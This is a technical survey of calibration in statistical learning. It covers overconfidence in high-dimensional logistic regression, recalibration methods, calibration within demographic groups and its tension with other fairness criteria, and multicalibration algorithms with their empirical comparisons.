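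Suppose the learner returns a vector $\hat\theta$ that points slightly away from $\theta$, at an angle $\psi$. Two points that mirror each other across the axis of $\hat\theta$ receive the same prediction, but one of them lies closer to $\theta$ and has a higher true probability. In the whole population the two deviations cancel. If the dividing line runs between the two points, each group contains only one of them and the deviations remain. The group calibration error is therefore at least

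$$\frac{\sin\psi\,\sin\beta}{2\pi},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\hat\theta$. Liu and colleagues give this expression without $\sin\beta$, because their proof assumes that the line separates every mirrored pair, which happens only when $\beta$ is a right angle. For a random $w$ the missing factor averages $2/\pi$, so the constant changes but the rate doesn't.

The last step is to show that $\psi$ is typically at least of order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the learner does. If two candidates for $\theta$ are a distance of that order apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of a labelled sample is at most $n/12$ times the squared distance, so it stays bounded as $n$ grows. No test can then reliably determine which candidate generated the data. A learner that always found the direction more precisely would provide such a test, so no such learner exists.

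For $n = 2{,}000$, the average excess risk of ERM in this problem is about 0.0002 by standard least-squares formulas, and its square root is about 0.015. The group error from the wrong direction alone averages about 0.005. This error shrinks at the same rate as the square root of the excess risk, so the square root in the bound is unavoidable for groups.

### Why well-specified logistic regression is overconfident

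The lower bound does not show whether the predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression is overconfident overall, even when the model is correct and has far fewer parameters than training cases. Overconfidence therefore does not require a model large enough to memorise its training data, although such memorisation is a common explanation for it.

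They assume that the $d$ coordinates of an input are independent standard normal variables and that $f^*(x) = \sigma(w_*^\top x)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ is the logistic function. ERM minimises the cross-entropy without a penalty and returns a weight vector $\hat w$. The error at level $p$ is

$$\Delta_p = p - P\big(y = 1 \mid \hat f(x) = p\big),$$

which is positive for $p > 1/2$ when the model is overconfident there. Levels below 1/2 are symmetrical. Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together so that $d/n$ approaches a fixed ratio $r$, while the length of $w_*$ stays the same. If $r$ is small enough, $\Delta_p$ converges to a positive number at every level between 1/2 and 1, and for small $r$ this number is proportional to $r$. The overall calibration error is also proportional to $d/n$.

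Their proof starts from an exact formula for $\Delta_p$. A prediction of $p$ means that the model's score $\hat w^\top x$ equals $s = \sigma^{-1}(p)$. This fixes the component of $x$ in the direction of $\hat w$ and leaves the perpendicular components free, and for Gaussian inputs they are still independent standard normals. If $\theta$ now denotes the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_*$, the true score $w_*^\top x$ has a known part and a random part, and

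$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\cdot s + \|w_*\|\sin\theta\cdot Z\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Three things can make the true frequency less extreme than $p$. If $\hat w$ is longer than $w_*$, the model's scores are too large. If $\hat w$ points in the wrong direction, $\cos\theta$ is below 1, so only part of the score carries over to the true score. The wrong direction also adds the random term, and since the logistic curve is concave for positive scores, averaging over this term lowers the frequency further.

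One of their simulations has $n = 2{,}000$, $d = 100$ and $\|w_*\| = 1$. Solving their limiting equations numerically for $d/n = 0.05$ gives a $\hat w$ equal to about $1.06\,w_*$ plus a perpendicular error of length 0.54. The error in any single coordinate is small, but the squared errors add up over the 100 coordinates. By Pythagoras, the length of $\hat w$ is about 1.19, and its angle with $w_*$ is about 27 degrees.

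For a prediction of 0.80, the score is 1.39. Dividing by the inflated length lowers the probability to 0.76, multiplying by $\cos\theta = 0.89$ lowers it to 0.74, and averaging over the random term lowers it to 0.73. So about 73% of cases predicted at 80% are positive, and about 83% of those predicted at 90%. Even if $\hat w$ were scaled back to the correct length, its direction would still be 27 degrees off, and only about 77% of cases predicted at 80% would be positive.

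Averaged over all inputs, the calibration error is about 0.045. The general bound is 0.11, since the classical excess risk is 0.025 nats. For $\|w_*\| = 1$ and small $d/n$, the calibration error is approximately $0.96\,d/n$. Because the constant is close to 1, $d/n = 0.05$ is itself a good estimate here.

The general bound is loose here because nearly all of the excess risk is grouping loss when $d/n$ is small. The perpendicular error has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and it spreads the true probabilities at a given prediction by the same order. The grouping loss is therefore of order $d/n$, like the excess risk itself, while the calibration term is only of order $(d/n)^2$.

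Bai and colleagues checked the theory with $d = 100$ and ratios $d/n$ from 0.01 to 0.25, using five simulated datasets for each ratio. They needed no test set because the formula gives the error of any fitted $\hat w$ exactly. The fitted models were overconfident at every ratio, and more so at higher ratios. The average curves almost matched the predicted limits.

They also fitted a multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 training images from five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 3,072 features. These inputs are not Gaussian, and a linear model does not describe the labels correctly. They then repeated the experiment with artificial labels drawn from the fitted model, so that the linear model was correct. The classifier was overconfident both times, and more so with the artificial labels. A wrong model therefore did not cause the overconfidence, at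 least in the repeated experiment.

### How an error of order d/n fits with the lower bound

The result of Bai and colleagues is consistent with the lower bound because the lower bound applies to calibration within groups. Their rate, $d/n$, can therefore shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed number of parameters. On the circle, the constant prediction 1/2 belongs to the model class and is perfectly calibrated overall, so no lower bound on overall calibration can hold for every learner.

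The two results also use different limits. On the circle, $d$ is 2 and only $n$ grows. Bai and colleagues note that in this classical limit $\sqrt n\,\Delta_p$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, so at a given level the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. When $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, the random fluctuations vanish but the bias of order $d/n$ remains. For finite samples, Bai and colleagues expect a result of order $d/n$ with extra terms such as $1/\sqrt n$.

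A recent result on the length of the weight vector supports this. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, study the same Gaussian model with a true weight vector of length $R \ge 1$. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the length of $\hat w$ is wrong by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^3}{n}} + \frac{R^2 d}{n}.$$

The best earlier bound was of order $\sqrt{R^3 d/n}$. No estimator can avoid the first term, even if someone reveals the true direction to it. Chen and Mazumdar conjecture that the second is a bias of ERM itself. In the proportional limit with a small ratio $r$, they prove that ERM overestimates the length by approximately

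$$\frac{r}{2R\,\mathbb{E}[g^2\sigma'(Rg)]},$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. Their simulations agree with this formula in finite samples, but a proof that the bias must be this large in finite samples is still missing.

For $R = 1$ and $r = 0.05$, the formula gives an excess length of 0.17, close to the 0.19 from the full equations. The standard deviation of the length across samples of 2,000 cases is only about 0.06, so almost every sample produces an overconfident model. For moderate signal strengths, the bias is larger than the fluctuations when $d$ is well above $\sqrt n$, which is about 45 here. With five inputs and 2,000 cases, chance would largely determine the sign of the error.

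Chen and Mazumdar also construct an estimator of the length that removes the bias and achieves the order $\sqrt{R^3/n}$. But as the 27-degree example showed, the correct length is not quite the right target for calibration.

### An activation function that produces underconfidence

The logistic function is one choice of activation function, which turns a score into a probability. Bai and colleagues repeat the analysis for other smooth, increasing and symmetric activation functions, still assuming that the model is correct and that training uses the matching convex loss. With $s = \sigma^{-1}(p)$, the error for small $d/n$ is approximately

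$$\Delta_p \approx \frac{d}{n}\Big(a\,s\,\sigma'(s) - \tfrac12\, b\,\sigma''(s)\Big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the activation function and on $\|w_*\|$ (about 5.9 and 4.8 for logistic regression with $\|w_*\| = 1$). The first term comes from the reduced score and always pushes towards overconfidence. The sign of the second depends on the curvature of the activation function. Where the curve is concave, the second term adds to the overconfidence, so an activation function that is concave for all positive scores makes the model overconfident at every level above 1/2.

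Underconfidence requires a curve that is strongly convex at small positive scores. Their example is very close to

$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

with the value 0 below this range and 1 above it. The curve is flat at zero and then steepens, so averaging over the random part of the true score raises the frequency of positives. Near $p = 1/2$ this outweighs the first term. The effect is weak, and in simulations it appeared only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. No activation function can produce underconfidence at every level, since an increasing curve that never exceeds 1 has to become concave somewhere. Overconfidence is therefore the usual result of unpenalised ERM in this setting, but not a universal law.

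### Regularisation, and the uncertainty that calibration misses

Most practitioners add a penalty on the size of the weights. Bai and colleagues expect a penalty to improve calibration as long as it shortens $\hat w$ without turning it too far from $w_*$. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculate the effect exactly. They fit logistic regression with a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ to Gaussian inputs, but their labels come from a probit model, in which the true probability is $\Phi(w_*^\top x/\tau)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a larger $\tau$ means noisier labels. As $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion,

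$$\Delta_p = p - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(m/q)\,\sigma^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{1 - m^2/q + \tau^2}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the inner product of $\hat w$ and $w_*$ divided by $d$, and $q$ is the squared length of $\hat w$ divided by $d$. In their scaling the true weight vector has $\|w_*\|^2/d$ close to 1, so $m/q$ is the factor that multiplied the score in the formula of Bai and colleagues, and $1 - m^2/q$ is $\sin^2\theta$. The penalty changes $m$ and $q$, and a small system of equations determines both.

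Without a penalty the model is overconfident, as before. For $\tau = 2$ and $p = 0.75$, the error levels off at about 0.0011 as $n/d$ increases, rather than going to zero, because no logistic curve matches a probit curve exactly. This remaining error is the approximation error from the start of the section. With fewer than about 2.4 cases per dimension, a plane separates the two labels perfectly and the unpenalised weights grow without limit.

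As $\lambda$ increases, overconfidence turns into underconfidence, so some intermediate value gives good calibration. Clarté and colleagues compare two ways of choosing $\lambda$ on validation data: minimising the number of mistakes and minimising the logistic loss. The two models have almost the same error rate and loss on new data, but in most settings the model chosen by loss is much less overconfident. With few cases per dimension it can be slightly underconfident, and with many cases and noisy labels the model chosen by error rate is better calibrated. The usual pattern probably arises because the number of mistakes depends only on the direction of $\hat w$, so it does not directly show whether $\hat w$ is too long.

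*Rethinking Early Stopping* derives the calibration and refinement errors of penalised logistic regression in the same kind of limit. Plotting both against the penalty strength $\lambda$ shows how much each contributes to the cross-entropy.

Clarté and colleagues also compare logistic regression with the Bayesian classifier, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighted by each vector's probability given the data. This classifier requires knowing the process that generated the labels, but it is calibrated at every level, even with limited data. With ten cases per dimension, $\tau = 0.5$ and almost no penalty, logistic regression misclassifies 17.4% of new cases, the Bayesian classifier 17.3% and $f^*$ itself 14.8%. Logistic regression is about as accurate as is possible with this much data, but it is still overconfident.

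Among inputs that receive the same prediction from logistic regression, the true probabilities and the Bayesian predictions have the same average, so the calibration error is the same whether measured against $f^*$ or the Bayesian classifier. But the true probabilities vary much more around that average than the Bayesian predictions do. This spread is the grouping loss, which recalibration cannot remove. The smaller spread of the Bayesian predictions indicates that no method could recover most of the remaining differences between these inputs from the sample.

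Better calibration can come with less precise predictions for individual inputs. Clarté and colleagues found that the Bayesian predictions at a given output varied more when they chose $\lambda$ by the loss instead of the error rate, even in settings where the calibration was better.

### Estimating and removing the error

The formulas above depend on $w_*$, which nobody knows in practice. However, they need only its length and its angle with $\hat w$. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, use this to build a calibrated predictor. They scale the problem so that $w_*$ has length 1 and replace the original prediction by

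$$\mathbb{E}_Z\,\sigma\!\left(\cos\hat\theta\cdot\frac{\hat w^\top x}{\|\hat w\|} + \sin\hat\theta\cdot Z\right),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is an estimate of the angle. This is the true frequency from the formula of Bai and colleagues, now used as the prediction. In the example with 2,000 cases, it would change 0.80 to 0.73. If $\hat w$ is perpendicular to $w_*$, all inputs get the same prediction. For Gaussian inputs with a known covariance, Li and Sur prove that the angle can be estimated accurately enough for the calibration error to vanish as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. In the limit, no other function of the score has a lower expected loss, whether one uses squared loss or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

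They also analyse Platt scaling, a standard method that multiplies the score by one number and adds another, choosing both to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out data. As the held-out set grows, Platt scaling converges to the same predictor if the activation function is a probit curve. The logistic function is close to a rescaled probit curve, so the result should hold approximately for logistic regression too, and Platt scaling would then remove nearly all of the overconfidence.

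Medical researchers often have too few patients to set some aside. They commonly measure overconfidence by the calibration slope, the coefficient from a logistic regression of new outcomes on the model's score. A slope below 1 means the scores are too large in magnitude, and in the example with 2,000 cases it is about 0.72. A common remedy is to shrink the weights by multiplying them by an estimate of the slope. The estimate comes from bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) tests this remedy in simulations with 200 bootstrap datasets per model. The remedy brought the median slope close to 1 but also made the slope more variable, which removed much of the benefit with small samples. The paper advises against using shrinkage as a reason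 to collect less data.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, prove that the bootstrap estimate of the calibration slope can stay biased when the number of predictors grows in proportion to $n$, however many times one resamples. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct patients, so the refitted model has more predictors per patient than the original. It is also evaluated on the original data, which include both patients used to fit it and patients who were not. With a weak signal, two equally common outcomes and a small $d/n$, the estimated slope is too high. In the extreme case of no signal, it is about 1/2 when the true slope is 0. Multiplying the weights by an estimate that is too high leaves the model overconfident.

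Their alternative needs only the original fit. If $\hat p_i$ is the fitted probability for patient $i$ and $v_i = \hat p_i(1 - \hat p_i)$, they find the number $\hat\lambda$ that solves

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\hat\lambda v_i}{1 + \hat\lambda v_i} = \frac dn$$

and add $\hat\lambda(\hat p_i - y_i)$ to the patient's score. This undoes the pull that each patient's own label exerted on the fit. With 2,000 cases and 100 inputs as above, $\hat\lambda$ is about 0.27. A patient with a fitted probability of 0.80 moves down to 0.79 if the label was 1 and up to 0.83 if it was 0. The adjusted scores and the labels then have the same joint distribution, in the limit, as scores and labels for new patients. Computing the calibration slope from them therefore gives a consistent estimate without any held-out data.

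Park and Lee prove this for Gaussian inputs and for some designs that include binary or skewed inputs. It fails for some inputs whose overall scale varies randomly from patient to patient. For those inputs, the estimates of squared loss and cross-entropy remain biased even in the limit.

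## Does ordinary training also calibrate predictions within groups?

A model can be calibrated for a population but badly calibrated for some groups within it. In the table of fifty cases, half of the twenty cases with a prediction of 0.5 were positive, so that row had no calibration error. But suppose the twenty were ten women, eight of them positive, and ten men, two of them positive. Then the prediction was 0.3 too low for the women and 0.3 too high for the men.

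Liu and colleagues use two quantities to measure such differences. Let $A$ be an attribute that divides the population into groups, such as gender or age band. The group calibration gap compares each prediction with the frequency of positives among members of the same group who receive it:

$$\mathrm{cal}_f(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - P(y = 1 \mid f(x), A)\big|.$$

The sufficiency gap compares the frequency within the group with the frequency in the whole population:

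$$\mathrm{suf}_f(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|P(y = 1 \mid f(x)) - P(y = 1 \mid f(x), A)\big|.$$

If the sufficiency gap is zero, someone who already knows the prediction learns nothing more about the label from knowing the group. This is weaker than group calibration. For example, if a model predicts 0.8 for everyone and the frequency of positive labels is 0.6 in every group, its sufficiency gap is zero but its calibration gap is 0.2. For a single group $a$, $\mathrm{cal}_f(a)$ and $\mathrm{suf}_f(a)$ are the same averages taken over only that group's members.

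### The bound for a single group

The excess risk now needs a different benchmark, the true probability for someone who knows both the input and the group:

$$f^*_A(x, a) = P(y = 1 \mid x, A = a).$$

Within group $a$, the frequency of positives at a given prediction is the average of $f^*_A$ over the members who share that prediction. The argument for the whole population therefore works inside the group and gives

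$$\mathrm{cal}_f(a) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - f^*_A)^2 \mid A = a\big]}.$$

A model's loss is an average over everyone, so we need to relate this to the population. The population's mean squared distance is at least the group's share of the population times the group's own mean squared distance. Dividing by the share and using the curvature constant $c$ gives

$$\mathrm{cal}_f(a) \le \sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L(f^*_A)}{c\,P(A = a)}}.$$

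If the excess squared loss is 0.001, the calibration error is at most 0.03 for the whole population, $\sqrt{0.001/0.05} \approx 0.14$ for a group that makes up 5% of it, and 0.32 for a group that makes up 1%. Theorem 2.3 of Liu and colleagues has an extra factor of 2, which raises the bound for the 5% group to 0.28, but the factor is unnecessary in their proof for the calibration gap. It is also unnecessary for the sufficiency gap, because among all functions of the prediction, the overall frequency $\bar f$ is the closest in mean square to the frequencies within groups, so $\bar f$ is no farther from them than $f$ is.

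The bound holds with equality if the model is wrong by 0.14 for every member of the 5% group and exactly right for everyone else. The overall calibration error is then at most 0.007, so a check on the whole population could easily miss the group's error.

More training data shrinks the excess risk, but small groups benefit more slowly. Liu and colleagues prove this with two copies of the circle problem from their other lower bound. A share $p$ of the population lies on one circle and the rest lies on the other. Each circle has its own unknown direction, and only about $pn$ of the $n$ training cases carry information about the small circle's direction. With constant probability, the overall excess risk of ERM is of order $1/n$, while one of the groups on the small circle has an error of order at least $1/\sqrt{pn}$. The upper bound has the same order. With 20,000 training cases and $p = 0.05$,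 the small circle is about as hard to learn as it would be from 1,000 cases alone.

### When the inputs do not reveal the group

If the inputs determine the group, $f^*_A$ is the same as $f^*$ and the benchmark is the familiar one. Otherwise the model has to compete with a predictor that knows more than it does. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk into three terms:

$$L(f) - L(f^*_A) = \Big(L(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g)\Big) + \Big(\min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) - L(f^*)\Big) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(f^*_A \mid x\big).$$

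The first two are the usual estimation and approximation errors. The last is the variance of the true probability across groups among people with the same input. Neither more data nor a richer model class can reduce it, because it depends only on what the inputs contain.

Suppose nothing in a hospital's records distinguishes smokers from non-smokers. One patient in five smokes. Smokers have a 50% risk of some complication, and the others have a 30% risk. The best available prediction is 0.34 for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but 0.16 too low for smokers and 0.04 too high for the rest. The variance term is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064, and the bound for smokers is $\sqrt{0.0064/0.2} \approx 0.18$.

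Suppose the hospital now records coughs, which 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have. We assume that risk does not depend on cough among patients with the same smoking status. The best prediction becomes 0.44 for patients with a cough and 0.31 for those without.

| | Share | True risk | Gap without cough data | Gap with cough data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
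| Non-smokers | 80% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| Variance term | | | 0.0064 | 0.0030 |

The proxy halves the error for smokers. But the one in ten smokers without a cough now get predictions that are almost 0.2 too low, a larger error than before.

For cross-entropy, the last term is the conditional mutual information between label and group, which is the information the group adds about the label once the input is known. Without the cough data, this term is 0.014 nats. With $c = 2$, the average gap over all patients is then at most 0.083, and the actual gap is 0.064. Liu and colleagues use a different inequality that gives a bound twice as large. They also cover continuous attributes such as age, where the extra term shrinks as the inputs predict the attribute more accurately.

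### Experiments on income and reoffending

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with logistic regression on two public datasets. They used the Adult dataset, which has 14 features for 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the Broward County dataset, which has 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Florida in 2013 and 2014, to predict whether someone reoffends within two years. They trained the models on 80% of the data.

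On the Adult data, people were sorted into ten bands of predicted probability, and the frequency of high incomes in each band was compared across groups. With all features available, the model was close to calibrated for both gender and race. When the group attribute was removed from the inputs, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. Either the other features predicted the missing attribute well, or the attribute added little to the income prediction once those features were known. The intervals also overlapped in most or all bands for groups defined by age, education, type of employer, working hours, and combinations of race and gender.

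Overlapping intervals are weak evidence for small groups. The test set has about 9,800 people, so a group of 5% has about 490. If they were spread evenly over ten bands, each band would hold about fifty people, and the interval around a frequency of 0.5 would extend 0.14 in each direction. Intervals that wide could overlap even if the error were large.

The experiments that vary the excess risk are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained models on increasingly large samples, drawing ten at random for each size, and measured the sufficiency gap on test data. Both the loss and the gap fell as the sample grew, and for race the gap approached zero. Noise in the test set cannot explain the trend, because the test set stayed the same size. Using fewer features or a stronger penalty on the weights raised both the loss and the gap, as the theory predicts for a more restricted model class.

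The Broward results are noisier. The sufficiency gap for race fell with more training data, but the gap for gender started at about 0.03 and stayed there. With so few people, it is hard to know whether that 0.03 is real miscalibration or sampling noise.

### The conflict with separation and independence

In 2016 ProPublica reported that a widely used score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The organisation behind it replied that their score was calibrated by race. Both statements can be true, because equal false positive rates and calibration within groups are different criteria.

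Independence requires the average prediction to be the same in every group. Separation requires this among people with the same label, so that people who don't reoffend get the same average score whatever their group. (Stricter versions require the whole distribution of scores to match.) Liu and colleagues measure the departures by

$$\mathrm{ind}_f(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathbb{E}[f \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big|, \qquad \mathrm{sep}_f(A) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathbb{E}[f \mid y, A] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid y]\big|.$$

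Let $Q$ be the average difference between a group's base rate and the overall base rate, and let $N$ be the share of the label's variance that remains once the input and the group are known. They prove that

$$\mathrm{ind}_f(A) \ge Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L(f^*_A)}{c}}, \qquad \mathrm{sep}_f(A) \ge N Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L(f^*_A)}{c}}.$$

The reason is simplest for independence. The average of $f^*_A$ in a group equals the group's base rate, so $f^*_A$ has an independence gap of $Q$. A predictor with small excess risk is close to $f^*_A$, so it must have nearly the same gap.

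A model that is calibrated within each group can still violate separation. Suppose two groups of equal size have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, and every individual's true risk is either 0.8 or 0.2. Half of the first group and one in six of the second have a risk of 0.8. A model that predicts these risks exactly is calibrated in both groups, but people who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.32 in the first group and 0.23 in the second. A court that treated everyone above 0.5 as high risk would wrongly flag 20% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 5% in the second.

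In this example $Q = 0.1$ and $N = 2/3$, and the separation gap is exactly $NQ \approx 0.067$. The guarantee is weaker for a trained model. With an excess squared loss of 0.001, the separation gap must be at least 0.003, and with an excess of 0.0001 it must be at least 0.047. If the labels are perfectly predictable, $N$ is zero and the conflict with separation disappears. Earlier impossibility theorems, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2017, covered exactly calibrated scores, while the bounds here also apply to scores that are only approximately optimal.

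Consistent with this, the separation gap in the experiments on the Adult data did not fall as the training sample grew, and on the Broward data the gap for race settled at about 0.05.

### Is group calibration evidence of fairness?

In their published abstract, Liu and colleagues present group calibration as a by-product of unconstrained learning, contrary to the view that it requires active intervention. On this reading, a modeller can expect group calibration without training for it specifically, given enough data, a rich enough model class and inputs that reveal the group.

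They also conclude from the theorem that if almost any well-fitted model is calibrated within groups, passing a test of group calibration shows little beyond a good fit. They consider group calibration an appropriate notion of fairness only where one already expects unconstrained learning, given enough data, to be fair. Even a model that predicts only each group's base rate passes the test.

A failed test is more informative because, by the per-group bound, it proves that a better model exists, though that model may need the group as an input. Such failures do occur in deployed systems. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that the calibration of a score for selecting high-risk patients differed by race. This difference could give the groups unequal access to care.

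### Multicalibration

So far $A$ has been a single attribute. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018 to cover many overlapping groups at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) illustrates the idea with a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. In each group, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should have the adverse outcome. The groups might include women, people over sixty and women over sixty.

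For a predictor with finitely many values $v$ and a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of groups, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, define the multicalibration error as

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_v P(f = v,\, g)\,\big|\mathbb{E}[f - y \mid f = v,\, g]\big|,$$

where $g$ stands for membership in the group. The sum equals the group's share of the population times its calibration gap. A gap of 0.14 in a group of 5% therefore counts as only 0.007. With this weighting, and if the inputs determine membership in every group, the per-group bound limits the multicalibration error to $\sqrt{(L(f) - L(f^*))/c}$, however many groups there are.

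The collection cannot include every possible group, because only a perfect classifier would be calibrated on all of them. As Hansen and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is badly calibrated on the set of cases it gets wrong. In practice, the groups are therefore defined by recorded features and simple combinations of them.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm, called HKRR after their initials, that corrects an existing model. It finds a group and a level of prediction at which the average prediction differs from the frequency of positives, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no large difference remains. If the shifted predictions cover a share $p$ of the population and the difference is $\delta$, shifting them by $\delta$ lowers the squared loss by $p\delta^2$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration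 for Large Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that the correction never raises the expected loss but makes the model more complex. Its own theorem is about neural networks that need no separate correction.

The algorithm needs many labelled cases. According to Hansen and colleagues, the usual guarantee requires on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\lambda^{1.5})$ cases, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error and $\lambda$ is the width of each band of predictions. If both are 0.1, that is about 316,000 cases before any constant factor.

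### Does explicit correction improve on ERM?

Setting data aside for the correction leaves less for training the model, so Hansen and colleagues compared three uses of the same data: ERM alone, ERM followed by ordinary recalibration, and ERM followed by a multicalibration algorithm. For the last, they tested HKRR and a newer family of algorithms, HJZ, that treat the problem as a two-player game.

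The experiments used five tabular datasets (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits), two text datasets and two image datasets, each with between 10 and 20 overlapping groups. The models ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned transformers with 90 million parameters, and the experiments included more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. The main measure was the calibration error in the worst group, not weighted by the group's size. This error was computed using smECE, a kernel-smoothed version of the ordinary calibration error that differs from the smooth calibration error defined earlier.

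The table gives each algorithm's worst-group error on the medical dataset, MEPS, with the best settings found for that algorithm. Isotonic regression is an ordinary recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores and ignores the groups.

| Model | ERM alone | Isotonic | HKRR | HJZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
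| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

No correction produced a statistically significant improvement in the top three models, which were already well calibrated overall. The other three improved a lot. HKRR had the same error and accuracy for all six models. Its accuracy was 0.835, compared with 0.864 for the neural network alone. The results were probably identical because the best setting used the whole training set for the correction, which the study allowed, so the original model no longer mattered.

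However, an error of 0.08 in the worst group is large compared with the overall error of about 0.02. Some of it may be noise, because MEPS has about 11,000 people and the study included groups as small as 0.5%, which would be about 55 people before setting any aside for testing. The study found that no other method did better than ERM with this much data, which is weaker than showing that ERM calibrates every group.

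On the income, marketing and credit data, correction reduced worst-group calibration error by at most 0.01 for the well-calibrated models. On the mortgage data, it reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.07, even for neural networks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that correction does not help simple networks on tabular data. Hansen and colleagues attribute the exception to ERM's poorer calibration on a harder problem. The neural network's worst-group calibration error there was lowest when 40% of the data was held out, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

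Correction helped more on text and images. HKRR reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer on tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a ResNet trained on Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also dropped from 0.867 to 0.848. On a dataset of online comments, HKRR lowered the error of the language model DistilBERT from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Since isotonic regression doesn't use group information, much of DistilBERT's error within groups must have been ordinary miscalibration shared across groups.

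Reusing the training data for the correction, in order to avoid the trade-off, raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1 on the credit data. When a network already fits its training set closely, the algorithm finds few errors there to correct.

### Larger datasets and newer corrections

Later studies give more support for explicit correction. Jin and colleagues found that ERM alone often left substantial errors on census, image and text data. Their baselines for the census tasks were linear models, which may have a large approximation error.

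The same caution applies to *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which corrected logistic regression on eleven tabular datasets. The method fits boosted decision trees in several rounds, and each round also takes the previous round's prediction as input. It stops when the loss on validation data no longer improves. The user names the features that matter, and the trees find the groups. Across all groups that these features can define, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, against 12% for the method of Jin and colleagues, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for HKRR. On a short list of groups fixed in advance, which were given to the method of Jin and colleagues and to HKRR but not to MCGrad, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 51% for the method of Jin and colleagues, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for HKRR.

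The gains were only 3% on MEPS and 4% on the credit data, in line with Hansen and colleagues, but 93% on a census employment task with 3.2 million people. Part of the difference comes from the measure, which divides miscalibration by its expected sampling noise, so the same miscalibration scores about 17 times higher in a dataset 290 times as large. The rest fits the theory, because with millions of cases nearly all of logistic regression's excess risk is approximation error, which a set of trees can reduce. MCGrad also lowered the cross-entropy by 10% on average, so the original models' loss was well above the best possible.

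Tax and colleagues also tried MCGrad on models in use at Meta. On one platform, the existing models were boosted trees with Platt scaling, a much stronger baseline, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27 models. On another, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of 120 models. ERM with a rich model class had evidently left errors that MCGrad could correct. But these results cover only loss, ranking quality and overall calibration, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement was within groups.

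Whether correction justifies holding out data is still unsettled. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, note that correcting a model with held-out data must do better than training the original model on all the data, and that it does not always do so. They analyse a method similar to MCGrad and prove guarantees for the worst group, but their sample requirement does not necessarily improve on the standard one. It can also be difficult to check whether ERM has already produced a multicalibrated predictor. For rich collections of groups, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor.

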